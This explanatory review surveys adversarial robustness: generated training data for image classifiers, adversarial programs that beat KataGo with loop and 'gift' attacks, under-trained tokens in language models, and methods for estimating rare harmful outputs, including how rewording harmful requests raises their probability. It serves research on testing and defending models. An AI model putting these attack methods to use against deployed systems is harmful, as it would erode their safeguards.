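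Liu and colleagues tested both remedies on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 52.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training it for five more epochs on additional data raised this accuracy to 55.49%. Also giving hard images less weight and penalising predictions that change under attack raised it to 56.99%, so the additional data accounted for more than two-thirds of the total gain.

If hard images do harm mainly because they are isolated, suppressing them should help less when there is more data. The evidence is thin but consistent with this. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing added 1.1 points to TRADES and 0.6 to robust self-training, which uses extra data. Zhang, Hong and Zhao's weights added 2.6 and 1.3 points respectively.

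### Generated images

Real photographs that match a dataset are hard to find in large numbers, so researchers turned to generative models. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that images from diffusion models also improve robustness. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the standard method. A diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images generates between 1 million and 50 million new ones, and the network trains on them with 10-step PGD and the TRADES loss. They call this method arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

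It is a little surprising that training on generated images helps, because the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier also has. One likely reason is that the classifier trains on each generated image only once or a few times, which gives it little opportunity to memorise how to resist attacks on that image. The generator may also have learned how images vary between the training examples, which ordinary classifier training does not require.

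Huang and colleagues also found that adding generated images made the features in the network's hidden layers easier to separate, which Gorton and Lewis would interpret as less superposition. Huang and colleagues then trained the classifier to make its representation of each attacked image resemble the diffusion model's representation of the original. This raised both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

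How far can more data go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the runs. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains.

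Their best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the little over 10²¹ that their best network used. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still lists 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which matches RobustBench's top entry in April.

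Other measurements also show diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that, for networks with mathematically proven robustness, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy. According to *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ten times more training data cuts the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cuts it by about 13.4%. Its tests cover common image distortions and attacks made without access to the network, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

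Part of the gap to 100% comes from attacks that make an image's original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer match their original labels. If the estimate is right, these images account for about two-fifths of the network's errors under attack. The study was small, but it suggests that a budget of 8 is sometimes enough to change what a CIFAR-10 image shows, even though Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes are much farther apart than that.

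The success of generated data supports the claim that a shortage of training examples limits robustness. It is weaker evidence about thinly sampled regions in particular, because a generator that imitates the data distribution produces mostly ordinary images. With 300 million images, a subpopulation that had one member in the original training set would have 6,000 if the generator reproduced it at the same rate. Those 6,000 images might vary like real members of the group, or they might be near-copies of one photograph, since Li and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models can reproduce their training data. A direct test would add the same number of new images to thinly and densely sampled regions and compare robust accuracy on atypical test images. That accuracy stayed near 10% however researchers weighted the original training set.

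## Rare failures in deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but programs that play games or write text can also perform very well on average and fail on unusual inputs. The most thorough studies of this are about Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it trained mainly on positions that arise in those games.

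### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these outputs to search possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its reply to a move, but had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary started from random play and, as it improved, faced stronger versions of KataGo.

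Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then ended the game while ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, lures it into building a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs,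 so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing Go well.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, such loops rarely occur in human games, but a simple strategy creates them reliably.

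An adversary in Go can play any legal move and is not limited to small perturbations. The resulting positions are therefore more like the natural inputs far from the training data on which image models fail than like slightly altered photographs.

### Training the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with the loop attack already under way. These games made up only 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

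Since so few extra games made such a difference, ordinary self-play had probably contained far fewer of these positions, as the low-density explanation predicts. The results of later attempts to remove the weakness fit that explanation less well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on loop positions, whose share had grown to a few tenths of a percent of games. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its judgements from small local patterns, and its developer, David Wu, had suggested that this might lead it to a local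 rule for judging groups that fails on large loops.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions, December 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a loop | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
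| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. But the adversaries kept finding new versions of the loop, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People can defend against all these versions about equally easily.

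During those nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's games were against an adversary that plays for loops, so loops were common in its training and only particular versions were rare. A shortage of examples can explain why the weakness arose, but not why KataGo failed on a slightly different loop after training on so many. Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play, because playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may discourage exploration. They still think training on enough different attacks might work. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many KataGo could be trained on.

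In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, but the rule rarely affects ordinary games, so the network probably had little reason to learn when it matters.

In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

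### Under-trained tokens

The rarity of an input in training is easier to measure for language models. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary separately, often from different text than they use to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which the model GPT-J cannot reliably repeat.

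Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's parameters. A model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training adjusts an input embedding only when its token appears, apart from weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. An embedding very close to zero therefore suggests an under-trained token. In models that use the same embeddings to read and to predict tokens, training pushes the embeddings of tokens that are never the right prediction in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo compare each embedding with the average for tokens known to be unused.

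They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to be repeated. They count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. They usually confirmed 5% to 50% of the tokens tested, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo, an open language model whose developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in its training data. The embedding measures followed these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on 49,575 OLMo tokens, of which 191 failed. Of these failures, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious tokens, a failure rate of about 18%, compared with 0.03% among the rest.

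A comparison between models also suggests that the training data is the cause. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo use essentially the same vocabulary, which was built from GPT-NeoX's training text, but OLMo trained on other text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo, although the models also differ in other ways. A single document can create such a token. Several in the code model StarCoder2 came from one file that repeats a long string of placeholder Latin to show how long a variable name can be.

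OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many under-trained tokens. They either invented a different word and then could not tell it from the original, or fell into repetition. One token appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer. Unusual inputs can also weaken a model's safety training, and Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens may make this easier.

This is the most direct evidence that a model fails on an input because it hardly ever trained on it. However, the failure involves single tokens, while most rare prompts are unusual combinations of common tokens. The study does not show how models handle those combinations.

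### Prompts and positions of unknown density

For most deployed systems, nobody outside the developer can count how often prompts similar to a given one appeared in training. Even with the data, someone would have to decide which prompts are similar enough to count. The Go studies also report no measured frequency for loops in self-play, only an inference that they were rare.

Go also shows why the rarity of an individual input explains little about failures. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nearly every middle-game position is new to KataGo, yet it plays most of them very well. Feldman made the same point about photographs.

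The known failures are also a biased sample, because researchers searched for them. Nobody has counted the equally rare positions that KataGo handles well. A fair test would draw rare and common inputs at random, match them for difficulty and compare failure rates. The token study comes closest, because it tested nearly the whole vocabulary and could compare frequent tokens with rare ones.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

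Developers can estimate how often a rare failure will occur without knowing its cause. If a model fails on one query in a million, ten million queries will produce ten failures on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Estimating the failure rate is hard when the test set is too small to contain such a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. They fed random text to three small language models and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token next. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, having measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

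Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then correcting the estimate with importance weights. Another method can estimate this probability without finding an input that causes the failure. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

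Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that fail, so it can miss failures that are hard to search for. The tests were also far from real use, because the input tokens were chosen independently and each output was a single token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's comparison corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the correction, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate their probabilities.

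Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the step before. At each step, the method keeps the internal activations closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates did better, so it may suit a developer checking for catastrophic failures.

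A failure can also be rare because a model samples its answers at random and only occasionally gives a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its most predictable answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. The researchers also estimated the probability of a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

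Ordinary rewording changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other users make the same request. The study did not measure how common each wording was in training, so the riskier wording may not have been rarer.

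### Forecasting from the tail of a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst case among many queries from a much smaller test. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the score

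ψ = −ln(−ln p)

of the worst query grows in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has p = 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is based on −ln p falling by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives p ≈ 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and p ≈ 2% for the worst in 100,000.

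Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

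Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries. But they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, which is little more than twice as many. Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts were for 1,000 times as many queries as they started with, still far short of the billions that a widely used model receives.

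All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. An attacker can make them differ on purpose. Loops are rare in ordinary games of Go, so a forecast based on such games would probably have predicted that KataGo would almost never lose to them, but KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against an adversary that builds loops.
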